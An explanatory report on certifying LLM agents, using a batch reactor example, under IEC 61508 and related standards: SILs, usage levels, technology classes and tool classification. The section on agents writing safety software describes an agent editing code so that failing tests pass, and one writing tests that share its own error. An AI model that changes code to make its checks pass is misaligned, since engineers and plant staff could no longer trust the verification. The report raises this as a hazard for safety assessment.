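# Certifying LLM agents under existing functional safety standards

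## What functional safety certification requires and what an LLM agent is

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. These systems include the sensors, electronics and software that keep a machine, vehicle, chemical plant or medical device from injuring people through a malfunction. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical technology, sets out the general method in IEC 61508. Many industries with dangerous equipment follow that standard or a related one. An engineer who follows the method produces evidence, and an assessor judges whether it is good enough.

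IEC published the current edition of IEC 61508 in 2010, and its software requirements suit programs that people specify and then write. The developer of a large language model (LLM) instead trains it on a vast body of text, without specifying in advance what it should output for each input. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that its text output causes actions. Engineers can connect an agent to a valve much as they connect one to an email account. Whether an assessor could certify the equipment depends on what the standards require and what the agent consists of.

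### Hazards, safe states and safety functions

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to the standard, uses an electric motor to show what counts as functional safety. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

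Functional safety defines its terms more strictly than everyday usage does. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety systems, takes these definitions from IEC 61508. It describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. The aim is to reduce risk below that level, since engineering cannot eliminate it entirely. The preferred way to do this is to design the hazard out. The next is to add guards and protective devices, and functional safety belongs to this step.

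A batch chemical reactor illustrates these terms. It is a stirred vessel that makes a product one load at a time. In this example, the plant feeds in one ingredient gradually during the reaction, and a cooling jacket removes the heat the reaction gives off. According to a European Commission bulletin on reactor accidents (2016), heat removal rises linearly with temperature while heat production rises exponentially. Beyond some point the cooling cannot keep up, which engineers call thermal runaway. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, points out that the major hazard may be the pressure that develops, which can burst the vessel, rather than the temperature itself.

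In one accident from the Commission's bulletin, an operator seems to have loaded a 40-tonne mixture with 30 tonnes of the reactive ingredient instead of the 20 in the recipe. The vessel's safety valve was too small for the reaction, and the vessel burst, killing three people and throwing heavy parts of the installation as far as a kilometre. The wrong quantity was enough to start the accident without any component breaking.

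A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the risk is tolerable. For many machines, that means "off". Closing the reactor's feed is not enough, because the unconverted material already inside keeps reacting. If cooling fails at reaction temperature, this reaction raises the temperature in proportion to how much material is left, and the heat may trigger a further decomposition. The reactor's safe state therefore requires the feed to be shut and the cooling to be running, and perhaps a means of venting or quenching.

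A safety function is an action that puts or keeps equipment in a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. IEC's introduction gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis might show that the brake must come on before the cover lifts more than 5 mm and must stop the blade within one second. These requirements define what the function does. A separate risk assessment determines the required safety integrity, which is how certain it must be that the function will work. This depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

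IEC 61508 also separates the equipment under control (the vessel, its jacket and its pipework) from the control system that runs it. The reactor's control system is a programmable controller, an industrial computer that reads the sensors and moves the valves to hold temperature and feed rate at chosen values, called set-points. A separate protection system, a high-pressure trip with its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve, shuts the reactor down when the pressure passes a limit, whatever the controller is doing. In its guidance on control systems, HSE asks that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the control system. Where the two share a power supply, a sensor or a maintenance crew, HSE expects the company running the plant to consider how one cause could disable both.

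Process control exists mainly for economic reasons, and a plant may leave it outside the safety standard. If it does, it may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for the control system, or roughly one failure in eleven years of continuous running (Brown, 2000, *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*). This limit stops plants from crediting an ordinary controller with unrealistic reliability to justify a cheaper trip system. According to HSE, it follows that if somebody claims a lower rate to show that the risk is tolerable, the control system is providing safety functions and counts as safety-related.

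### Random and systematic failures

Safety systems fail in two ways. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation mechanisms in the hardware. For example, a valve spring corrodes or a relay contact welds shut. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer with thousands in service can estimate a failure rate. Engineers can then calculate how much a duplicate channel, a self-test or a yearly inspection would reduce the chance that the system fails when it is needed.

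A systematic failure is linked deterministically to a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. Software fails only in this way because code does not wear out. A program with a wrong comparison fails every time the triggering conditions occur, on every copy, including any installed as a backup. A specification that leaves out a hazard produces the same kind of failure, even if the programmers implement it perfectly.

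The standards quantify random failures because failure rates are available for them. For systematic failures, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability "cannot in general be quantified". Testing cannot supply the missing figure, because in practice nobody can test all possible behaviour of systems this complex, as IEC's earlier introduction notes. The standard instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, which are drawn from practical experience in industry and are more demanding at higher levels of integrity. They cover how developers specify, design, code, review and test. If a developer meets all the requirements, IEC allows the claim that the safety function has reached its numerical target.

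The failure probability assigned to a safety function that runs on software rests partly on measured hardware failure rates and partly on a convention that careful work of a recognised kind deserves a certain level of confidence. Decades of experience with conventional software support this convention. ISO/IEC observes that functions built with machine learning are developed less from a specification and more from observed data, and that the catalogue of measures against systematic failure needs to be extended to cover them.

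### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most dependable. Each level has two numerical ranges. One is for the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) and applies to functions that the plant uses no more than about once a year. The other is for the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) and applies to functions used more often or continuously.

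| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction at low demand | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's pressure trip belongs in the PFD column as long as it rarely has to act. Brown's example of a continuous function is a temperature loop that must hold the temperature below a limit at all times. No demand triggers such a function, and the hazard begins when it fails. The bottom row also contains the lowest figures that can be claimed for a single safety-related system. IEC accepts no claim below a PFD of 10⁻⁵ or a PFH of 10⁻⁹, because it considers these figures to be what relatively complex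 systems can achieve at present. For comparison, HSE's guidance assumes that an operator who must respond to an alarm will typically fail one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

For a low-demand function the required level follows from a short calculation, which Brown sets out. Let F_np be the frequency of the hazardous event with no protection in place and F_t the frequency that the plant can tolerate. The protection then has to satisfy

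PFD = F_t / F_np

Suppose the control system would drive the vessel to bursting about once in eleven years, the best rate a plant may claim for an ordinary controller. Suppose also that the plant can tolerate one burst in 10,000 years (an invented figure, since IEC 61508 leaves the tolerable level to others). The trip then needs a PFD of about 0.0011, just inside SIL 2. If the control system were less reliable and caused a dangerous excursion every year, the same tolerance would require a PFD of 0.0001, which is SIL 3.

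A SIL belongs to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the final valve. Certification bodies also certify components, and people speak of "SIL 2 software" or a "SIL 3 transmitter", but HSE warns that quoting a level for a component does not remove the need to show that the complete function reaches its target. The 2010 edition introduced a separate term for elements, systematic capability, which expresses confidence that an element's protection against systematic failure suits a given SIL.

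### From hazard analysis to certificate

The work follows a fixed order. The team defines the equipment and its surroundings, then analyses the hazards and risks assuming no protection is in place. From this it derives the overall safety requirements and allocates them among electronic systems, other technologies such as relief valves, and external measures such as blast walls. Each electronic system gets its own specification before engineers design and build the hardware and write the software. After installation and commissioning, the team carries out safety validation, checking that the installed system meets its safety requirements. The standard also covers operation, maintenance, modification and scrapping. Documentation, functional safety management and functional safety assessment continue alongside these steps. In the assessment, people with a required degree of independence judge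 what the project has achieved.

Several other standards apply the same way of thinking to particular industries:

- IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 to the process industries and would normally govern the reactor's pressure trip.
- ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D that depend on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it.
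- ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machinery control systems in a simplified form, and grades them by performance level instead of SIL.
- IEC 62304 sets life-cycle requirements for medical device software and sorts it into safety classes A, B and C by the harm that its failure could contribute to.
- DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software, grew up separately from IEC 61508 but likewise asks for more rigorous development evidence as the consequences of failure get worse.

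The IEC issues standards but does not certify compliance with any of these. In the foreword to IEC 61508, it states that it provides no attestation of conformity and takes no responsibility for the bodies that do. "Certified" therefore means that another organisation, such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL or exida, has examined a product or a development process against a published scheme and found that it meets the scheme's requirements. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. A manufacturer can also declare conformity itself, and customers then decide how much to trust that declaration.

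A certificate is also not the same as legal permission. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, explains that the enforcing authorities in Britain require a demonstration that a system is safe. For established technologies, companies normally provide this by conforming to standards. Where no suitable standard exists, they can argue from first principles.

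The parent standard is about to change. Voting on its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition clarifies how far its scope covers artificial intelligence by grading technologies together with the AI component's role.

### How an LLM agent works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

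p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called temperature, unrelated to the reactor's temperature. At a low T, nearly all the probability falls on the highest-scoring token, and raising T shifts some of it to the other tokens. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Setting T to zero makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time, which removes one source of variation in the output but leaves others.

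An LLM generates numbers the same way it generates words. It samples a set-point of 82 °C as a token or two, like any other text. Training makes a sensible value likely, and a well-trained model may encode a great deal of chemistry, but no separate mechanism inside the model keeps the value within the vessel's limits.

The scores come from billions of numerical parameters, or weights. The model developer first adjusts these weights until the model predicts existing text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and use tools. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product, usually starts from the finished weights. It steers the model with a system prompt, a standing text at the start of the sequence. For the reactor, the system prompt might contain the recipe, the operating limits and an instruction to call a human operator if a reading looks wrong. These instructions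 enter the model as tokens, like the sensor readings and operator messages that follow. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this training does not enforce a limit the way controller code does.

The model acts through tools, which are functions that the deployer lists in the prompt with a name and a format for each. When the model outputs a request in that format, such as one to set the feed rate to 12 litres a minute, an ordinary program outside the model reads the request, may check it, and carries it out. The program then adds the result to the sequence as more text, and the model runs again. An agent is this loop repeated for minutes or days. A model can take in only a limited length of text at once, so for long-running agents the software stores summaries or notes in files and later puts some of them back into the sequence. The agent's behaviour may therefore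 depend on a note stored days earlier.

Most deployers did not train the model they use. They either access it through the developer's servers or download published weights and run them on their own computers. They rarely see the training data and had no part in training decisions. If they rely on the developer's servers, the developer may also replace or withdraw the model. An engineer buying a pressure transmitter for a safety function can ask its maker for failure data and a safety manual. The makers of general-purpose models write their documentation for a much wider market, in which very few customers are building safety-critical systems such as reactors.

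An agent on the reactor would receive temperature, pressure and level readings from the programmable controller at intervals, along with the state of the batch, and would output a temperature set-point and a feed rate. The controller would accept these values and move the valves to reach them. The pressure trip would have its own sensor and valve and take no input from the agent. In IEC's terms, the agent would be part of the control system. HSE's guidance, written when parts of the first edition of IEC 61508 were still in draft, covers similar systems. It describes the use of an expert system, or another "deductive or learning system", for direct process control as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks.

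The agent could fail dangerously by feeding too fast while the vessel is still cool. The unreacted ingredient would accumulate, and the reaction would run away once the batch warmed up. Every sensor, valve and processor could be working correctly, so this would not be a random hardware failure, even though the software had randomly sampled the token that led to it. The definition of a systematic failure also fits awkwardly, because the same readings might have produced a harmless feed rate on another run. But only a change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software would remove the fault, so it belongs with the systematic failures, which the standards control through the way people develop software. According to IET's guidance, safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system operates deterministically and that its operation is safe across all its functions, but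 the methods for building AI differ so much from those in the conventional standards that developers will need other arguments.

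## How the standards classify an AI component by its role and technology

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has almost nothing on artificial intelligence. Tables in Part 3, on software, grade development techniques at each SIL from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The table on software architecture includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a grade of "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

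The row covers only programs that predict and correct faults in a system while it runs, though some engineers read it as a ban on AI. The accompanying description in Part 7 describes rule-based programs, with rules that engineers derive from the specification. A language model that picks a feed rate for a reactor is not correcting faults, so the row does not cover it. Developers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor. Under the 2010 edition, an LLM agent is therefore subject to the ordinary software requirements.

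ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some of them explicitly forbid it. Its technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024, is meant to help developers in the meantime. A technical report describes methods and imposes no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it, but TR 5469 provides the vocabulary that the newer standards use. An engineer places an AI component on two scales, one for its role in the system (the usage level) and one for how far the technology can meet functional safety requirements (the technology class).

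### Usage levels

ISO/IEC gives six usage levels as an example of how to grade roles. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a safety-related system, B1 and B2 are for AI that only helps to develop one, and C and D are for AI outside the safety function. The same agent, with the same model, can be used at any of these levels. The right-hand column applies the levels to the batch reactor.

| Level | Position of the AI component | A reactor agent in that position |
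|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | Reads the trip's pressure sensor and decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but with no automated decision-making | Watches the trip's sensor for drift and reports it to maintenance staff |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Writes the program that runs in the trip |
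| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision-making | Drafts test cases for that program, which engineers review |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Chooses the temperature set-point and feed rate, with a conventional trip in place |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it by segregation and control of its behaviour | Writes batch reports on a computer that cannot send anything to the plant |

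An agent that only chooses set-points belongs at level C. ISO/IEC's example of this level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often the system has to act. The frequency of the accident is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the trip's PFD. If the trip has a PFD of 0.001 and the control system causes a demand once in eleven years, the vessel bursts about once in 11,000 years. If an agent's poor set-points cause one demand a year, the vessel bursts about once in 1,000 years, even though the trip is unchanged. If the agent causes more than one demand a year, the trip no longer counts as a low-demand function, and the engineers have to assess it by its hourly failure rate instead.

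An agent can stay at Level C only if the plant claims a dangerous failure rate for it no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for ordinary controllers. If the plant claims a lower rate, the agent counts as safety-related. Suppose a plant manager argues that the agent is so much better than human operators that dangerous excursions will happen once in a hundred years, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and buys a cheaper trip on that basis. The agent's own decisions now provide part of the required risk reduction, so it moves to A1 even though its software has not changed.

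ISO/IEC also includes the opposite case in level C, where the AI clearly adds risk reduction and its failure would not be critical to keeping the risk acceptable. An agent that looks for early signs that unreacted ingredient is building up, and warns the operator, would fit if the plant already met its safety target without the warning.

ISO/IEC says the evaluation of diagnostic work at level A2 can change with the importance of the diagnosis. A drifted sensor may stop the trip from working, and engineers often count automatic fault detection when they calculate the trip's PFD. If they count the agent's detection, a missed fault makes the real PFD higher than the calculated one. If the agent only adds a comment to a yearly inspection that would find the fault anyway, the plant relies little on the agent.

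For level D, ISO/IEC gives the example of separating the AI from the safety function with a sandbox or a hypervisor, which confine a program on a shared computer. With an LLM agent, the engineer also has to check its tools, passwords and network connections, because the agent could reach the plant through any of them. The agent can also affect the plant through the people who read its output. An operator who sees "cooling normal" in an automatic report may put off checking the jacket, which makes it hard to argue that the report has no effect on safety. A cautious assessor might place a report-writing agent at level C if operators read its reports during a batch, and at level D if only the accounts department reads them afterwards.

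### Technology classes

A component belongs to class I if its developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. This takes considerable work even for ordinary code. The 61508 Association (2023), a British group of organisations that apply IEC 61508, publishes a guide for assessing software against Part 3 of the standard, and the guide's targets for the software life cycle alone fill nearly eighty pages.

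Class II covers technologies that cannot fully satisfy the existing standards, but for which engineers can identify the properties the component needs and other methods of achieving them, such as additional testing. A technology is in class III if nobody can identify a set of properties together with methods that would achieve them.

AI can be class I. ISO/IEC describes the favourable case as one where a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output, so that the model is transparent and sufficiently complete. On the reactor, a program might estimate the heat of reaction from the flow and temperature of the cooling water, using a few coefficients fitted to plant data, and an engineer could check every term against the physics.

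A small neural network that estimates how much unreacted ingredient is in the vessel is a plausible class II component. It has perhaps five numerical inputs, all with known limits. Engineers could use a reactor simulator to generate test cases across the whole range, measure the largest error and retrain the network where it does badly. They could not review its weights line by line, as they would review code under Part 3, but they would know which properties it needs and how to check for them.

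For class II components, ISO/IEC proposes a procedure that divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing a model from the data and human knowledge, and processing inputs into outputs. For each stage, the developers select properties that suit the application and derive acceptance criteria from them. An LLM deployer would struggle to do this because the model developer carried out the first two stages where the deployer could not observe them, and mostly before anyone considered connecting the model to a reactor.

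The third stage is within the deployer's reach, but it has its own difficulties. ISO/IEC lists five problems in checking AI systems:

- no specification exists beforehand;
- engineers cannot separate one particular behaviour from the rest;
- tests cover only a limited part of what can happen;
- the behaviour is hard to predict;
- it may drift over time.

All five apply to a reactor agent. The inability to separate behaviours may cause the most trouble in practice. If a test shows the agent feeding too fast into a cold vessel, the deployer can add a sentence to the system prompt or train the model further. Either change could also alter what the agent does when the cooling pump stops, so the deployer would have to retest that too.

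There is a reasonable case for putting some LLMs in class II. The ISO/IEC scheme is intended for a specific application, and engineers choose the properties case by case, so a model's class can differ between uses. The reactor agent outputs only two numbers. A simulator could serve as a test oracle, a source of information for deciding whether a test has passed, because it can calculate whether a given feed rate leads to a runaway. A deployer could also remove most of the uncertainty about the agent's inputs by freezing the weights, setting the temperature to zero, replacing free text with a fixed list of readings and erasing the agent's notes after each batch.

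Restricting an LLM agent to a fixed list of readings and two output numbers would also remove most of the reasons for using one. A small purpose-built network could do that job and would be much easier to examine. An LLM agent is attractive because it can read a maintenance note, understand an operator's question or respond to a combination of readings that nobody foresaw. Those inputs have no list of permitted values, so engineers cannot say what fraction of them they have tested. An agent that accepts open-ended inputs therefore belongs in class III today, at least if it makes safety decisions. A restricted agent might reach class II, but the deployer would have to show this for the particular model and plant, and would still lack evidence about the model's training.

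Putting a limiter between the agent and the valve makes the plant safer, because a conventional program can reject any feed rate above the safe maximum. The limiter then performs the safety function and can be class I. The agent moves from level A1 to level C, but its class stays the same.

### Combining role and class

The two scales together determine what a developer has to do. For a class I component, the existing standards apply as usual. For class II, the developer has to assemble a set of requirements appropriate to the usage level, using the properties, tests and protective measures that ISO/IEC describes. For class III, no such set exists. At level D the class hardly matters, because the component cannot affect the safety function, and the engineers work on proving that the two are separate.

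An LLM agent at level A1 is therefore the combination for which the scheme offers no method. This applies to a SIL 1 trip as much as a SIL 3 one, because the classes depend on whether suitable methods exist, and a lower target does not create them. Level C is less clear, because the ISO/IEC scheme still has a class III component there, with a possible indirect effect on safety and no accepted way to show how large that effect is. The practical answer is to assume the worst about the agent when specifying the trip, so that the safety argument does not depend on evidence that the model behaves well. If the trip can handle the highest demand rate that the valves and pumps physically allow, the agent's class no longer affects the result.

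The classification also applies to only part of the product. Developers can write the ordinary program around the model under Part 3, like any other software. The computer has random hardware failures with measurable rates, as a relay does. In the 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC expressly allows the SIL concept for hardware that runs software of class I, II or III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a "SIL 2 capable" processor for language models. The certificate would cover failures such as a corrupted memory cell, but not a disastrous feed rate that the processor computed correctly.

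### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is now adding the technology classes to IEC 61508 itself. The final draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, adds "software technology classes" I, II and III, related to artificial intelligence. Part 1 sets the scope. In the draft that national committees voted on between February and May 2025, the standard applies to class I, and to class II when combined with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in the note about hardware. Under that wording, a class III component's software has no route to conformity with IEC 61508.

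In the corresponding draft of Part 3, by contrast, IEC says that the software requirements apply to classes I, II and III, with no condition about TS 22440, though a note refers to it "for further details". This wording would give a supplier only weak evidence that the standard now accepts LLMs, because a standard can apply to a product that fails it. IEC's conformance clause requires a demonstration that all the relevant requirements have been satisfied, so the developer of a class III component has to satisfy Part 3 if it applies.

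The difference may be due to poor editing. IEC (2025) lists class I under one sub-item and classes II and III under another, which would be pointless if the same rule covered all three, so the drafters may have meant to attach a condition to classes II and III. The cross-references to the class definitions in Part 4 are also inconsistent. Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, but Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the Part 4 draft, IEC uses 3.2.17 for an unrelated term about software tools.

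Neither draft gives developers a new method for building a learned component. IEC states in the foreword to Part 3 that coverage of artificial intelligence, security and human factors is limited to references to external guidance. The detailed techniques in Part 3 are still for code.

Voting on the final drafts of Part 1, Part 3 and Part 4 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 still lists a clarification of the scope on artificial intelligence among the main changes. Its summary of the final Part 3 lists ten changes, including new rules for software tools and regression testing, but omits the entry on artificial intelligence that came first in the 2025 list. This omission does not prove that the scope clause changed, so a developer should rely on the clause in the published edition rather than either draft. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives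 early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, a certificate to IEC 61508 refers to the 2010 edition, which has no technology classes.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

For class II, the draft of Part 1 relies on TS 22440, a technical specification. A technical specification ranks below an international standard but, unlike a technical report, can contain requirements. Part 1 of TS 22440 sets the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 contains examples of application.

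TS 22440 Part 1 closely follows TR 5469 in subject matter. According to ISO/IEC, it covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI used to help create safety functions. For the last use, TS 22440 adds verification to the design and development covered by TR 5469, so it now explicitly includes an AI system that checks safety software written by others. The specification does not replace IEC 61508, and developers are to use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product.

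The abstract refers to "AI technology" in general and does not name any type of model. It therefore does not explicitly exclude language models, but a deployer cannot assume that the requirements were written with them in mind. The examples in Part 3 will matter a lot because assessors tend to look for precedents. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of those examples on 10 April 2026.

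If the third edition keeps the wording of the 2025 draft, a class II component can conform only in combination with TS 22440. The small neural network on the reactor therefore could not conform until that specification is finished. Publishing TS 22440 would not help a class III agent unless new methods or evidence moved the agent into class II.

### Whether a deep network can qualify at all

A deep neural network may not be able to reach class II. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who works on system safety, has criticised TR 5469 and calls the kind of component it covers "oracular subsystems". As with an oracle, people can count how many of the component's answers turn out right, but they cannot examine how it arrived at them. Functional safety depends heavily on that examination because testing cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as the standards require.

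The 2025 draft of Part 1 gives the doubt some support. IEC sets additional requirements for class II components, which implies that the standard's own requirements are not enough for them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives a partial answer in an annex on how far Part 3 can apply to each element of an AI system. On this view, a deep network has to satisfy a modified set of requirements that gives the same confidence as Part 3 in its current form.

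The disagreement is then about whether the substitutes deserve that confidence. Decades of experience support the convention that carefully developed conventional code can claim a numerical failure rate. No comparable record links, for example, a method of selecting training data to a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Supporters of class II could reply that conventional software had no such record either when the first edition appeared, and that a field can only acquire one by starting at low integrity levels. That argument seems fair for a small network behind a conventional trip, but it is weaker for LLMs, because developers replace the models so often that experience with one version may have little bearing on the next.

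### Agents that write safety software

Levels B1 and B2 are more promising for LLMs because the model never runs in the plant. An agent writes the trip's program, engineers check it, and the trip then runs ordinary code that behaves the same way every time. The assessor can inspect that code under Part 3, which was designed for such software.

The 2010 edition divides development tools, which it calls off-line support tools, into three classes. The output of a T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot contribute to the running program. A T2 tool tests or verifies, so a fault in it can leave a defect undiscovered but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the running program. An agent that writes the trip's code is T3, and one that writes test cases is T2. An agent can change class during a single job. If it can edit files and one of its tests fails,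 it may change the program to make the test pass, which makes it a T3 tool. A developer who wants to claim T2 must remove the agent's write access to the code.

For a T3 tool, Part 3 requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation, based on a record of successful use and on validation. Compiler makers can provide this. An LLM has no specification that states which program it should produce for a given request, and a new model version has no record of use. Where the evidence is missing, the developer must control the consequences of the tool's faults by other means, which in practice means checking the tool's output.

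The third edition covers tools in much more detail. A new Annex H sets requirements for off-line support tools, and Part 4 introduces "tool impact classes" TIC1 to TIC3 and a term for how well the process detects a tool's errors. Under the 2025 draft, developers classify a tool in the context in which they use it. The draft includes a table of rules for balancing impact against error detection, and separate procedures for custom and off-the-shelf tools. A general-purpose LLM would be an off-the-shelf tool with a high impact and little supporting evidence, so developers would have to rely mostly on detecting its errors.

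IEC distinguishes two ways of verifying a tool's output. In direct verification, a competent person reads the program and compares it with the requirements, without depending on any other software tool. Indirect verification, such as compiling the program and running tests, relies on other tools or takes place after the output has been integrated with other parts of the system.

The distinction matters because an agent can easily make the same mistake in a program and its tests. Suppose the specification sets the reactor's pressure limit at 6 bar absolute, but the agent reads this as 6 bar above atmospheric pressure. The trip will then act about 1 bar above the limit. If the agent also wrote the tests, they will check that the valve closes at the wrong pressure, and every test will pass. An engineer who reads the code against the specification might notice the error, since the engineer's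 understanding of "6 bar" does not come from the model.

Direct verification is feasible for a single trip, whose logic may fit on a page or two. It becomes much harder when an agent produces thousands of lines in an afternoon, because people read no faster than before and pay less attention when most of what they read is correct. A developer can keep safety programs small or ask the agent to write code in a restricted language that makes errors easier to spot.

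An agent can also write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program closes the valve whenever the pressure exceeds the limit, and a separate program, the proof checker, can confirm every step. IEC's definitions class this, somewhat oddly, as indirect verification because it depends on a tool, although it verifies this property more reliably than a person reading the code. The agent's reliability does not matter, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. The final draft of Part 3 clarifies the requirements for such formal methods throughout the software life cycle and refers to a 2024 technical specification on them. The engineer would still have to read the formal statement of what the program must do and check that "6 bar" means absolute pressure, but for a pressure trip that statement is only a few lines long.

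## Software requirements written for code and applied to a trained model

If an agent helps write a trip's program, an assessor can read the resulting code. But if the model itself runs in the plant and the safety argument relies on it, the model has to satisfy Part 3 of IEC 61508 as software. An LLM consists of an inference program, which is ordinary code that loads the weights and performs the arithmetic, and the weights themselves, which are several billion numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer.

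When an LLM does not meet a requirement of Part 3, the gap is one of form if the deployer can provide the same assurance through a different kind of evidence, and one of substance if nobody can provide that assurance.

### Specification and traceability

IEC requires a specification of the software's safety requirements before design starts, to catch omissions before anyone builds on them. The specification has to be complete, unambiguous and precise enough to test against. HSE's booklet *Out of Control* reviewed 34 control-system incidents and traced 44% of them primarily to the specification, more than to any other phase.

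A deployer can write part of such a specification for an agent. The permitted range of feed rates and the temperature below which the feed must stay shut are the same for a model as for a controller. The tasks that justify using an LLM are harder to specify. A testable requirement for "respond sensibly to a maintenance note" would have to cover every possible note and the right response to each. The system prompt cannot serve as the specification, because nothing forces the model to obey it.

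This gap is easier to see in DO-178C, which has two tiers of requirements. High-level requirements describe what the software does. Low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code from them without further information. An LLM has no low-level requirements, because training replaced that step. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, accepts that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down from level to level.

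Traceability links each requirement to its code and tests, and each line of code back to a requirement. These links reveal requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. IEC highly recommends traceability at SIL 3 and SIL 4. DO-178C, which grades software from level A (failure could be catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety), requires links between source code and low-level requirements at levels A to C.

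Suppose the reactor's specification includes a requirement numbered SR-14: while the vessel is below 60 °C, the feed rate must be zero. In a conventional program, one line implements it:

`if (vessel_temp_c < 60.0) feed_rate = 0.0;`

A reviewer can see that the comparison is in the right direction, that the units match and that no later line overwrites the feed rate. Tests at 59.9 °C and 60.0 °C check the boundary. The reviewer can also trace the line back to SR-14 and confirm that a requirement calls for it.

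Suppose the agent has to satisfy SR-14, and the deployer adds a sentence to the system prompt that forbids feeding below 60 °C. A reviewer can link SR-14 to that sentence, but the sentence does not set the feed rate. The model turns each token of the sentence into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Dozens of layers then multiply these numbers by large blocks of weights and mix in numbers from the rest of the sequence. The model sets the feed rate to 0 only if the token "0" ends up with the highest score. The same weights also help answer questions about cookery, and a reviewer who opened the weights file would find no entry to label "SR-14".

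Researchers can sometimes learn more than they could from reading the raw file by finding a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a concept such as "too cold", then suppressing it to see whether the output changes. If the feed rate rises, the pattern evidently contributes to the behaviour. But SR-14 also requires that nothing else override that behaviour, such as an operator's message that the batch is late, and no current method can show that for an LLM. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a study of LLMs in cars, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) describe the success of such interpretability work as generally limited.

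The backward links are missing altogether, because nobody can trace a weight to the requirement it serves. Without those links, there is no way to check for unwanted functions. This gap is substantive because most of an LLM's functions are ones the reactor does not need.

### Modules, languages and static analysis

IEC highly recommends modular design at every SIL. Each module should be small, with a fully defined interface, so that a reviewer can understand it and a change to it has limited effects. An LLM's layers divide up the arithmetic, but no layer handles only cold vessels or only cooling failures, so a change meant for one can affect the other. Feakins and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which further training on apparently harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, had unintended effects on a model.

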